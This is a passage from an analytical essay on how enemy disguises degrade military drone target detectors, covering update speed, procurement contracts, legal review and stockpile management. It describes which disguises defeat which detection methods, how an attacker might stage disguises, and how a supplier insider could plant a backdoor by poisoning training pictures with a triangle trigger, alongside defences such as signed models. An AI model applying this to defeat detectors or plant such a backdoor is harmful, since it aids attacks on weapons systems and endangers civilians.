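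A single unit also sees few examples. If ten units each record one striped truck a week, together they could collect 50 examples in five weeks, while one unit alone would need almost a year. Units should therefore share their pictures and test sets even if they train separately. Raft says its system records how people train and deploy each model, which would help a commander trace a bad update.

Separate models make the painters' work harder. Ukraine already uses more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, and a pattern that fools one may not fool another. Russia would need more losses to work out which patterns help, so $R$ should grow. But the detector side may also need to correct each system separately.

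### What would catch the striped truck

The table applies each method to a striped truck that no detector has seen. The entries are judgements, since nobody has published a trial.

| Method | Would it catch the truck? | Main effect | Likely next countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Probably, if the engine is warm | Higher stale hit rate, longer $R$ | A thermal cover over the engine |
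| Operator watching the video | Probably, if looking at the right feed | Higher stale hit rate, shorter $L$ | A civilian-looking truck, or jamming |
| Operator approving alerts | Only with a lower threshold | Fewer wrong attacks | Paint that lowers the score further |
| Training on random paint | Probably, if it included strong contrasts | Higher stale hit rate, longer $R$ | Boards or nets that change the shape |
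| Alarm for unfamiliar objects | Probably, but a person has to check | Shorter $L$ | A plain tarpaulin, or striped wrecks |
| Text or example pictures | Probably, once someone has noticed the stripes | Shorter $L$ | A look that also fits civilian lorries |
| Retraining by units | After some days, with enough pictures | Shorter $L$ | Another pattern |

A thermal camera is probably the best way to detect the first striped truck, because engine heat doesn't depend on paint and no one has to know about the stripes in advance. With the invented detection rates above and the looser rule, the average hit rate would be 0.80 even if corrections took six months and the enemy reacted in 30 days, about the same as for a single camera with corrections every six days. If the trucks also had thermal covers, the average would fall to 0.47, and fast corrections would matter again.

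Covers might take a while to arrive. The stripes appeared at the end of May, three to five months after Azov's longer-range drones entered combat in January or February. Russia can also simply carry military loads in ordinary civilian lorries, which it was reportedly already doing in June. These lorries have the right shape, heat and paint for civilian traffic, so they defeat nearly every method in the table, including a person watching the video. This tactic also puts civilian drivers in more danger.

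The side using the detector needs to know where such a lorry has been in order to find it. A scout drone that watched it leave an ammunition depot could follow it, whatever it looked like. The Azov officer said that drone crews already learn from intelligence which types of vehicle and cargo to look for, but declined to explain how.

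## Buying detectors that must keep changing

An army can use most of these methods only if it plans for them when it buys the drone. A chip with no free memory can't run a second detector, and a unit can't properly retrain a model if the supplier doesn't share the training images.

### Passing the test with a stale detector

Armies are used to buying finished products. The buyer writes a specification, the supplier builds to it, and the supplier gets paid if the product passes an acceptance test. For a truck detector, the specification might require it to find 90% of the trucks in 1,000 test pictures. If the enemy paints its trucks a month after delivery and drones using the detector start to miss most of them, the supplier owes nothing more. The detector still finds 90% of the trucks in the test pictures, so the supplier has met the contract.

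The buyer then has to order a correction as new work, and negotiating the order adds to the update latency. Suppose engineers could field a correction in six days, but the two parties first need 60 days to agree on its scope and price. If the enemy reacts in 30 days, the average hit rate in the earlier model falls from 0.79 to 0.45.

Fixing a price per correction in advance removes that wait, but a supplier who gets $200,000 for each correction earns more if the corrections are narrow and the next pattern defeats them. A supplier on a flat yearly fee profits most by making as few corrections as possible. Whichever way the buyer pays, it needs to measure how quickly and how well the detector recovers.

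It also needs several things that have little to do with the first model:

| What the buyer needs | What the contract could require | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The buyer owns the recordings and labels from its own drones | Another supplier can't use them |
| Labelling | A standing team with a guaranteed number of hours a week | Pictures wait while someone hires labellers |
| Test range | Vehicles, paint and range days at short notice | Engineers wait for painted trucks to turn up in combat |
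| Spare computing capacity | The first model uses at most half of the drone's memory | A larger model or a second detector doesn't fit |
| Delivery channel | Soldiers can replace the model without touching other software | Only new drones get the correction |
| Money | A yearly budget for updates until the drone leaves service | Updates end with the development budget |

For a large buyer, the updates are cheap. Ten a year cost about $2 million at the price assumed earlier. At the rate of use reported in September, a year's supply of Hornets would cost Ukraine about $240 million, so the updates would add less than 1%. A small army that buys 500 drones for $3 million would have to spend another $2 million every year on updates, so it has a strong reason to share a model, or at least a set of training pictures, with its allies.

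### The right to retrain

The Pentagon usually buys rights to the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment, and to train people on it. Those rights don't usually cover upgrades, as Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI. Upgrade work therefore tended to go to the original manufacturer, which had little competition. In 2006 Congress's audit office found that the Army and Air Force had trouble sustaining equipment such as the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter because they lacked rights to technical data.

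A detector's technical data include its weights, the labelled training pictures, the training program and the test set. With only the weights, another company could run the model and retrain it to recognize striped trucks, but it would need the original training pictures to keep the model from getting worse at finding howitzers under nets.

The Pentagon published a general handbook, the *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition*, in April 2025 and a supplement on AI programmes that August. Trope describes the supplement as a strategy guide for the officials who negotiate contracts. Those officials still have to get the rights from each supplier, preferably before the contract is awarded and competition ends.

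A supplier may also leave. Google was building image recognition software for the Pentagon's Project Maven when more than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that it cancel the work. The company carried on but did not seek a follow-on contract. Trope points out that a standard clause in American defence contracts obliges a supplier to keep working during a dispute. That would keep corrections coming until the contract ends, so the buyer should obtain the training material well before then.

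### Approval and the frozen model

According to Pierson, "approval processes freeze models in time", and the Pentagon should "buy learning systems, not frozen software". Officials normally approve one version of a detector, so each retrained version may need its own approval. Pierson wants the original authorisation to cover retraining, updating and performance monitoring.

Officials could approve a procedure for updating a model as well as the model itself. The procedure would set out which pictures the engineers may use, which tests a new version has to pass and who may release it. A version that only adds new paint patterns could then go out as soon as it passed, but one that adds a new type of target would still need a full review.

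Pierson gives no example of an approval delaying a correction, and no figure for the delay. The teams behind Project Maven and Project AMMO both fielded updates within about a week, which is some evidence against long delays. But people review the results of both systems before anyone acts on them, which makes frequent updates easier to approve than they would be for a weapon that picks its own targets.

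Pierson also complains that many American computer vision projects remain trials because nobody has planned how to bring them into regular service. This may matter just as much, because a trial usually has a temporary budget and its detector may stop getting corrections once the money runs out, however fast the approvals are. Pierson proposes that each project start with an operational sponsor, conditions for moving into service and a date when it will end if it hasn't met them.

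### Ruzic's two measures

Ruzic, a defence analyst, argues that the Pentagon relies too much on accuracy and reliability in controlled tests when it judges weapons. Ruzic says it should also consider the average time needed to field a change and the cost per effect, which is a programme's total cost divided by its confirmed battlefield results. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs $30,000 per target.

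The example assumes that every munition hits. Ruzic's main case is Russia's Lancet, which Russia claimed had a 77.7% hit rate by mid-2024, based on about 2,800 strikes. At that rate, each hit costs about $38,600. The true rate could be much lower if the count depends on published videos, because units have little reason to publish their misses. If a hit were five times as likely to be published as a miss (an invented ratio), a true rate of 41% would look like 77.7%, and each hit would cost $73,000, still far below $300,000.

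The Lancet figures provide almost no evidence about AI updates, however, because a hit rate depends on scouts, operators, the airframe and any software. The improvements Ruzic lists are mostly better antennas, stronger warheads, clearer video and longer flights. The article mentions automatic target detection on a reconnaissance drone that works with the Lancet, but doesn't report how often anyone retrained the detector or whether it improved.

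Ruzic's comparison of speeds is also uneven, because the five to ten years for Western programmes run from concept to deployment, while the weeks for Russia cover only modifying a weapon already in use. Elsewhere in the article, Ruzic says adversaries take six to 18 months to adapt. Ruzic also notes that German companies already send Ukraine software updates based on combat experience, so Western suppliers can move faster when the buyer lets them.

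Both measures are still worth having. Suppose half of all Hornet flights burn a truck while the detector is current, at a cost of $12,000 per burned truck. If the share of trucks the detector reports drops from 90% to 25%, and burned trucks drop in proportion, the cost rises to about $43,000. Ruzic suggests calculating cost per effect every year and treating a rise as a sign that the enemy is adapting faster. But with a six-day latency and a 30-day reaction time, a yearly figure would average over ten rounds of paint, so no single round would show up. A weekly figure might show them, though nets or bad weather could also raise the cost.

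Judging detectors by cost per effect can also encourage attacks on doubtful targets. A one-way drone that finds no target is often lost anyway, so attacking a doubtful vehicle costs nothing extra. Lowering the detection threshold could therefore reduce the cost per military truck destroyed while also destroying more civilian trucks. The measure needs a separate limit on false alarms.

Ruzic would go further and pay suppliers for confirmed effects. A detector supplier's income would then depend on traffic, weather and the skill of the crews. The scheme also can't work in peacetime, when there are no effects to confirm. Ruzic's proposal to set aside 1–2% of each major programme's budget for research into weaknesses found in combat is better targeted. The university projects Ruzic has in mind would take 12 to 18 months, which is far too slow to respond to paint, but the same share of $240 million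 would pay for 12 to 24 model updates.

### What the American and British deadlines cover

The Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that treats speed as decisive. The strategy calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", which roughly means keeping $L$ below $R$, but its specific deadlines apply to other things.

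The best-known one requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It refers to frontier models, the most capable general models that companies sell. Holland & Knight's summary for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), likewise describes a delivery schedule that the department is to agree on with AI vendors. The 30-day deadline doesn't cover a truck detector trained on secret drone video, because such a detector is never publicly released.

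| Deadline in the January 2026 strategy | What it applies to | Does it set a time for correcting a weapon's detector? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days from public release | Commercial frontier models | No |
| Seven days to justify refusing a data request | Requests from the department's chief AI office | No, but it could help engineers get pictures |
| 30 days to deliver data catalogues | All parts of the department | No, but it could show engineers which pictures exist |
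| Six months to a first demonstration | Seven priority projects | Only if a project includes one, and then only for a demonstration |
| 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording | Contracts for AI services | No |

The data rules could help detectors most. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But an office can take seven days to explain why it won't share its pictures, longer than the entire six-day update in the earlier example.

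The strategy also calls for one part of the department to quickly accept another's authorisation to operate, which is official permission to run software on a military network, but it does not say how many days this should take. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in law, which might include internal testing rules. Programme managers still have to follow the law, and Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 added binding requirements.

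Two other provisions fit weapon detectors better. The strategy tells programme managers to buy modular systems, with enough documentation for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help. If they treat the detector as such a part, they can update it separately. One of the seven priority projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A picture of a striped truck is technical intelligence, so using it to update a detector would be a natural test of that goal.

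The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway explicitly covers software in weapons. Its 2020 rules call for new capability at least once a year. That is a big improvement on a release every few years, but an enemy that repaints every month would use about a dozen patterns between annual updates.

British procurement targets mostly cover the time before a contract is signed. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, called in November 2025 for procurement times to fall from six years to two, according to Ruzic. The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, set targets for signing contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for modular upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Even three months is at the slow end of the reaction times reported from Ukraine, and engineers would start work only after the contract was signed. British buyers therefore need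 to include corrections in the original contract, because ordering each one separately would take too long even if the ministry met every target.

### Brave1 as a buyer

Ukraine's Brave1 does several jobs that other countries divide among separate offices. It gives grants to young companies, helps them test prototypes, provides training data through the Dataroom and connects them with military units. Ruzic writes that it moves civilian technology such as drones and AI vision into combat within weeks.

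Since 2025, units have also been able to order equipment from an online catalogue, Brave1 Market, using points they earn for strikes confirmed on video. This is close to a working version of Ruzic's cost per effect. If a drone's detector stops finding trucks, its crews earn fewer points and can spend them on a competitor's drone, without waiting for a ministry to cancel a contract. But because crews earn points for hits, they gain nothing by reporting a truck that the detector missed, even though engineers need the picture of that truck. Awarding a few points for each confirmed miss would fix this inexpensively.

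Engineers also hear about failures directly. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes repair vans, and workshops near the front or inside military units, where company engineers watch how their systems perform. The study credits this contact with much of Ukraine's speed, and also credits the government's refusal to regulate military AI, which let developers send new products straight to the front.

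That speed may still not be enough. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to answer a Ukrainian innovation and now sometimes need only two or three days. They were talking about new tactics and technologies in general, and their companies profit from a sense of urgency. If a three-day reaction time applied to paint, the average hit rate with a six-day latency would be 0.47, and cutting the latency to one day would raise it to 0.74.

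Ruzic doesn't think a country at peace could copy the whole system, which depends on donations, volunteers and soldiers who accept untested equipment because they may otherwise get none. A peacetime army can't use a faulty detector over a road with civilian traffic and fix it after complaints. It can still post engineers to units, keep a shared set of labelled pictures, give units some money to spend themselves and sign contracts that pay for corrections.

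It lacks an enemy who repaints trucks. The buyer can pay a team to play that part, with its own vehicles on its own range, without telling the supplier in advance which disguise to expect. The team would also discover problems unrelated to the model, such as a data request that nobody answers or drones locked in a storeroom.

### When slower approval is worth it

Approval also catches mistakes that a rushed update would put into service. Over 30 days, the hurried correction in the earlier example would flag 300 more civilian vehicles than the old model. With a 30-day reaction time, one more day of testing would lower the average hit rate from 0.79 to 0.78, or about 70 fewer detections on a road where drones see 5,000 military trucks a year. The extra day is well worth it if it has a reasonable chance of catching the fault. Sixty extra days would mean about 1,700 fewer detections, and probably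 no test of a small detector needs that long.

Legal review can take time too. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Britain and Ukraine are members. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can disagree about whether a retrained detector counts as a new weapon. Teaching a detector to recognise a known military truck with added stripes changes little, but teaching a drone to flag civilian-looking lorries changes who may be killed, so a lawyer should review that update even if it takes a week.

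The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons called for renewed testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. It set no duration for the testing. If engineers have automated the tests and have the images ready, this rule need not delay an update by more than a day or two.

Ruzic worries that reviews give an opponent time, and cites Chinese military writing that treats slow Western decisions as a weakness. He would keep ethical review for weapons tested in combat but require a decision within 72 hours instead of six months. Whether 72 hours is enough depends mainly on whether the reviewers have seen the system before.

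### A supplier who can change the model

Any channel that delivers corrections can also deliver a tampered model. The supplier may be in the best position to do the tampering, and an American appeals court recently accepted a related concern about a language model.

The dispute began when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the Department of War's systems a supply chain risk, and officials ordered its removal within 180 days. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

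The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority decided that this doesn't require a bad motive. It noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might change the model's design to block work the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

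Anthropic argued that it can't control its models once they are running in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A detector buyer can end the supplier's influence over the model by refusing every new version, but the model then becomes outdated.

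The judges asked whether the department had enough support for its fear, and gave it considerable deference on national security. They did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was not meant for a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. In August a federal court in California had set aside a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, as Krumins and Ligon (2026) record in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

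CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for companies that sell to the military. For instance, a detector company might insist that a person confirm every target and build that limit into its software. On the majority's reading, the department could perhaps call this a supply chain risk too. Some companies may then stay away, which would leave the buyer with fewer suppliers for its next correction.

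Someone at the supplier could hide a weakness in a detector, which security researchers call a backdoor. Suppose an employee adds 200 pictures of trucks with a small white triangle on the door to the training data and leaves the trucks unlabelled. The model may then learn to ignore any truck with a triangle. A regression test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because none of the test trucks has a triangle.

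The buyer can reduce this risk by holding the training pictures, having its own people check the labels and running the final training on its own computers. It needs largely the same rights to change suppliers. It can also have the drones reject any model file that lacks the buyer's digital signature, a code that only the buyer's secret key can produce. The signature proves that the buyer released the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't prove that the model has no backdoors, so checking the labels still matters.

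A supplier can do harm just by refusing to update a detector, because the old version works only until the enemy changes its paint. If a replacement supplier then needed 180 days, the time the department allowed for removing Claude, the detector could be out of date for half a year. An army that already had the images and a second team able to train on them might lose only a week or two.

### A clause that measures recovery

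A contract could set a target, such as 14 days, for getting a tested model onto 90% of devices after the first confirmed miss. It would need to define each of these terms.

The update time is measured from when the buyer confirms that the detector missed a vehicle with a new appearance. The supplier shouldn't be the one to confirm this, since it would gain by doing so late. This measure excludes the time before anyone notices the miss, so the contract should also require a regular review of randomly selected video, for instance 100 vehicles a week.

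A tested model has to find at least 80% of about 60 separate vehicles with the new look. The buyer can paint some vehicles itself if combat hasn't supplied enough. The model also has to do about as well as the old one on each important type of target, and raise no more false alarms than the old one on at least 600 different civilian vehicles. Otherwise a supplier could meet the deadline by lowering the model's detection threshold.

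The 90% applies to all working drones the army holds, including those in boxes. The remaining 10% allows for drones in repair or in transit. A brigade with 600 drones has to update 540 of them. Waiting for new drones from the factory, at the earlier rate of 20 a day, would take 27 days and miss the target.

The buyer should record who is responsible for each part of the delay, because a supplier can't speed up an army's paperwork. Suppose the buyer confirms a miss on 1 March but doesn't release the pictures until 5 March. The supplier delivers a model that passes the tests on 9 March, an official approves it on 10 March, and soldiers finish loading it onto the 540th drone on 18 March. The correction takes 17 days, three more than the target, and the supplier is responsible for four of the 17.

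## Planning for war with detectors that go stale

A contract that gives a supplier 14 days to correct a detector could work well in a war that lasts for years, but if the most important fighting happens in the first two weeks, the correction may arrive after that fighting has ended.

Ukraine and Russia have had years to film each other's vehicles in combat. Two armies that have never fought each other have pictures of each other's vehicles only from exercises, parades, satellites and other wars. Both can design disguises in peacetime, store them and bring them out on the first day of a war.

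Suppose one of them does, and the other's detector has the hit rates used earlier, 0.90 when current and 0.25 when stale. If the update latency $L$ is shorter than the first $D$ days of the war, the average hit rate over those days is

$$\bar h_D = \frac{0.25\,L + 0.90\,(D-L)}{D}$$

With a six-day latency, the average over the first 14 days is 0.62, compared with 0.79 over a long war. The first correction would probably take longer than later ones, because the engineers start without any pictures of the disguise, and jamming and cyberattacks disrupt the links that carry video back and new models out. If the first correction takes 12 days, the 14-day average falls to 0.34.

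A surprise like this probably helps an attacker more than a defender. The attacker chooses the day, so it can fit its disguises beforehand. The defender's drones then have to find the attacker's columns when their detectors are at their worst.

An attacker with three disguises would do better to use them one at a time. If it shows all three on the first day, engineers can work on them together and might finish in about a week. It could instead give each wave of trucks a different disguise before the wave sets out, so that no truck has to be repainted under fire. If a new wave sets out every six days, a detector with a six-day latency is stale for 18 days.

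### Signals kept for war

Wartime reserve modes are signals that armed forces hold back in much the same way. They were a concern in the US Air Force's 2024 exercise. *JP 3-13.1*, the US military's joint publication on electronic warfare, became the source for the term's definition.

Reserve signal modes are easier to keep secret than visual disguises, because operators can switch a whole force to a new mode within minutes and a satellite can't photograph it beforehand. Painting 2,000 trucks took four days in the earlier example, which is long enough for an enemy to spot the work by satellite. Fabric covers that a crew can pull over a truck in a few minutes would be much easier to keep secret than paint.

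However, a disguise may keep working longer than a signal after the enemy has seen each, because a signal library is easier to correct than a detector.

Air forces also have permanent staff for this work. RAND describes a US Air Force organisation that compiles intelligence on enemy radars and jammers and configures the equipment that responds to them. An army that relies on detectors needs people to gather intelligence on enemy disguises and update the detectors to handle them. They could look for large purchases of thermal sheeting, or for oddly shaped vehicles at a test range, and have engineers train the detectors on imitations before a war.

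### When to use a secret disguise

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied spies, cracked codes and new weapons. Using any of these risks revealing it, so a leader has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in an enemy's software. Each year brings an occasion with some level of stakes, and the owner uses the secret only if the stakes reach a threshold $k$. The value of the secret to its owner is

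$$V = \frac{q_k\, g_k}{1 - wP + q_k\, w\,(P-S)}$$

Here $q_k$ is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and $g_k$ is the average gain when they do. $P$ is the chance that the secret survives a year if the owner doesn't use it, $S$ is the chance that it survives if the owner does, and $w$ discounts later gains.

The table applies this to a disguise. The stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, a scale that Axelrod and Iliev use for international affairs, where rare events matter most. The discount of 0.9 is also theirs. The survival chances are invented. $S$ is 0.1 because photographs of a new disguise spread quickly.

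| Use the disguise when the stakes reach | Value if it usually keeps ($P$ = 0.9) | Value if it usually doesn't ($P$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at once) | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 14.9 | **11.8** |
| 8 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| 16 | **18.6** | 10.1 |
| 32 | 17.2 | 7.0 |

If the disguise stays effective while unused, the owner should save it for stakes of 16 or more. An opponent that trains its detectors on thousands of random disguises lowers $P$, because the training may cover the secret one by accident. The disguise then loses over a third of its value, and the owner should use it at stakes of only 4. Such training could therefore lead owners to use reserved disguises early, on occasions that matter less.

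Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes are the same every year, the owner of a secret should use it as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Russia was in roughly that position with its supply trucks in 2026. The trucks needed cover every day, and Russia had no obvious reason to save the stripes for later.

The model fits cyberattacks better than it fits disguises such as paint. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers within three years, so a software flaw can stay secret for years. No comparable figure exists for disguises. They also test the model on past cases such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on several unknown flaws and was likely to stop working if its makers waited. They apparently used it promptly. But it's easy to fit a model to a few cases in hindsight.

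The biggest uncertainty for an army that disguises its trucks is whether the disguise works at all. By the earlier estimate, confirming even a pattern that prevents nine losses in ten takes about 200 trucks, and a trial that size wouldn't stay secret. In peacetime, planners have no losses to count and probably no captured drones to test against, so they would have to rely on public detectors and on intelligence about the enemy's. Nets and boards that change a truck's shape seem more likely to work than paint, given how much foliage and netting hurt the detector that Stein and colleagues tested.

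Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be too confident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. An army that has watched its neighbour's trucks with an accurate detector for ten years could become overconfident in the same way.

Governments sometimes benefit from revealing a secret capability. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how they can do so for strategic effect, and his cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could potentially duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to counter it. A disguise usually meets the first condition, since there is always another pattern. Whether it meets the second depends on how long the adversary takes to update its detectors.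 A state loses little by showing a disguise to an opponent that needs six months to retrain, but an opponent that needs six days will have corrected its detectors before any war begins.

### Weapons in sealed containers

A company that runs a detector on its own server can fix it for every user by replacing one file, but an army may have thousands of munitions in sealed containers, each with its own copy of the model.

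Suppose an army has 10,000 munitions in individual containers, and two technicians need half an hour to open each container, load and check the new model, and reseal it. Fifty technicians working ten-hour days would need 20 days for one update, so ten updates a year would occupy them for 200 days. The army could instead keep 1,000 munitions current, which would take two days per update, and update the rest once a year. In a war, it would then have to fire the current ones first and rely on the technicians to update the others fast enough to replace them.

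Better containers would remove most of this work. A socket on the outside would let technicians load a model without breaking the seal. Or the launcher could hold the current model and copy it to each munition just before firing. Copying the 10-megabyte detector described earlier would take eight seconds at an assumed 10 megabits a second. The army would then have to update only its launchers, but an enemy who tampered with one could affect every munition fired from it.

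A stored model also becomes less accurate when nobody is trying to fool it. If the other side replaces 5% of its vehicles each year with types that aren't in the training pictures, 40% will be unfamiliar after ten years, and the hit rate would fall from 0.90 to about 0.64. Stored munitions record no video, so they would give no sign of this decline.

Checking whether a stored munition's detector has gone stale is cheap. Every copy of a model is the same, unlike rocket motors, which age differently and have to be tested by sample, so engineers can run one copy on recent pictures each year and learn the condition of the whole stock. They should also keep a few of the munition's computers in the laboratory to test new models on, because a ten-year-old chip may be too slow to run them.

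Depots need to record which model version the munitions in each container carry. A commander can then use munitions with old models against targets that have changed little, and save those with current models for trucks in new disguises.

### Buying for a low hit rate

If each drone meets one truck and hits it whenever the detector reports it, an army needs on average $1/h$ drones per hit, where $h$ is the detector's hit rate. For 100 hits, it needs about 111 drones with a current detector ($h = 0.90$) and 400 with a stale one ($h = 0.25$).

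Planning for the average of the two hit rates is a mistake. If the detector is equally likely to be current or stale when the war begins, the average hit rate is 0.575, and a planner using it would buy 174 drones. Those drones would hit about 157 trucks if the detector is current and about 43 if it is stale. The gap is this wide because every drone carries the same model, so a stale model lowers the hit rate of all of them at once.

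A cautious army can afford the extra 289 drones. At the Hornet's reported price of $6,000 each, they cost $1.7 million, about as much as eight or nine of the model updates priced earlier. The same margin in missiles at $1 million each would cost $289 million, so adding a second sensor to each missile would almost certainly be cheaper.

The margin doesn't have to cover the whole war. The table assumes a 90-day war in which an army wants to hit 20 trucks a day and the enemy has one new disguise, used from the first day.

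| Update latency | Drones used before the correction | Drones used after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no new disguise) | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 days | 480 | 1,867 | 2,347 |
| 30 days | 2,400 | 1,333 | 3,733 |
| 90 days or more | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |

Cutting the latency from 30 days to six saves nearly 1,400 drones, worth $8.3 million. An enemy with more disguises in reserve would raise the totals for the six-day and 30-day latencies, but not the total for the detector that is already stale for the whole war.

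The army also needs people to launch its spare drones. While the detector is stale, the army has to launch 80 drones a day instead of 22, so it needs nearly four times as many crews and launch sites in the week when the enemy is attacking them hardest. If it can't provide enough crews and sites, it can begin with targets that don't need a detector, such as bridges and fuel depots at known coordinates, and attack trucks once the corrected model arrives.

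### Exercises and shared pictures

An exercise could measure how long crews take to notice that their detector is failing. The organisers could put unfamiliar covers on the opposing team's trucks or secretly load a weakened model onto the drones. If 20 trucks go past and the crews report five, they may conclude that traffic is light, because only the organisers know the true count.

The exercise should continue after someone notices that the detector is missing targets. It can then show whether crews go back to watching the full video, whether headquarters releases the spare drones, and how a picture of the new cover reaches the engineers when the organisers have cut the usual link. Satellites will probably be watching, so the opposing team should use disguises that its own army doesn't plan to use in a war.

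Allies can help most if they share pictures before the war. Britain already has delayed access to Ukrainian footage, for example. The partners need to agree in advance on labels and on who may release what, because nobody will have time to negotiate in the first week of fighting. They can share pictures and still train separate models. Each additional partner also gives the enemy another chance to learn which disguises the detectors already recognise.

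### What Chinese writing says about slow review

Ruzic argues that China plans to exploit slow Western procedures. Ruzic cites two articles on "dissipative warfare" by Wang Ronghui, which the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* published in May 2023 and September 2025. According to Ruzic, Wang sees the delay that human review, certification and audits cause in the West as an opening for attack.

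K. Tristan Tang's summary of both articles, *Dissipative Warfare* (Jamestown Foundation), describes a much more general theory. Wang borrows entropy, or disorder, from physics. In Wang's theory, a side wins by keeping its own system in order while creating disorder in the enemy's, until the enemy can no longer operate as a whole. This requires a fast loop of sensing, deciding, acting and evaluating. The force tries to cause the most disruption while losing as little as possible. Its methods include political isolation and economic blockade, in peacetime as well as in war.

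Tang's summary doesn't mention Western weapons reviews, certification or human oversight. Ruzic's endnote for the claim about review cycles cites that summary and the same pages of a 2020 Chinese military textbook that Tang cites for general guidance on AI and on planning wars. Ruzic also lists both of Wang's articles by their Chinese titles, so the claim could rest on passages that Tang left out. But on the evidence Ruzic gives, the claim is better treated as Ruzic's application of the theory than as something Wang wrote.

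The application is reasonable, because a cheap disguise that makes thousands of drones unreliable would create a lot of disorder, and a slow correction would prolong it. But Ruzic groups together delays of very different lengths. A person may need seconds to confirm a strike, while certifying a new model can take months, and removing the person would not shorten the certification.

Ruzic also calls Wang's theory a doctrine, which is too strong. According to translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the same section of the newspaper, editors check the section's articles against military and party positions, so Wang's articles are acceptable opinion but not policy. The Jamestown Foundation summary counts about 130 articles on AI in that section since 2023 and reports finding no other public discussion of dissipative warfare. Wang once taught at an armoured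 forces academy, but Wang's current post is unclear. Tang still thinks the Chinese military will probably adopt the idea to some degree, partly because it fits existing guidance on attacking an enemy's critical systems.

War on the Rocks describes the Chinese goal as adapting one's own systems faster than the adversary does, a reading that is closer to the problem of stale detectors. An army is trying to do the same when it aims to update its detectors in less time than its enemy takes to react. It would need fast updates against any capable opponent, whatever Wang meant.

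### Legal review of an updated weapon

The 1977 protocol that requires reviews of new weapons doesn't specify when a software update makes a weapon count as new. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross extends the review to weapons that a state modifies after they have passed, but a full review of every update made in response to a new paint pattern would be impractical.

Lawyers could set limits in the original review, such as the types of target, the places where the drone may search without an operator, and the maximum false alarm rate. An update within these limits would need only a record of its test results, while one that exceeds them would go back to the lawyers.

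Engineers have to compare each update with the version that the lawyers reviewed and approved. If they test each update only against the previous version, small changes can add up to a large one without anyone noticing. Suppose each of ten updates raises the false alarm rate by a tenth. A test on 600 civilian vehicles wouldn't detect any single increase, but together they raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.3%. On the earlier road with 980 civilian vehicles a day, false alarms would rise from about five a day to nearly 13.

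A particular attack can also be unlawful even if the weapon has passed review. The protocol requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. A commander who knows the enemy has changed its disguises, and still sends out drones that attack without confirmation, would struggle to argue that the old test results were enough.

### Military loads in civilian lorries

The protocol allows camouflage and decoys. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Soldiers who open fire from a lorry disguised as a bread van would clearly break that rule. A plain lorry that carries shells to a depot is a harder case, because the disguise protects the load but isn't used to kill anyone. The disguise still exposes civilian drivers to attack, and both sides have duties to protect them.

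Retraining can't solve this. Suppose 300 lorries use a road in a day and 20 of them carry military loads (invented figures again). If the disguise is perfect, a detector can flag all 300 or none. Attacking every flagged lorry would hit 14 civilian lorries for each military one. The protocol requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the detector's report can't justify an attack without other evidence of what the lorry carries.

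At sea, the same tactic could draw other countries into the conflict. If a navy makes its supply ships look like merchant vessels, a detector trained to find the disguised ships may flag a neutral country's tanker.

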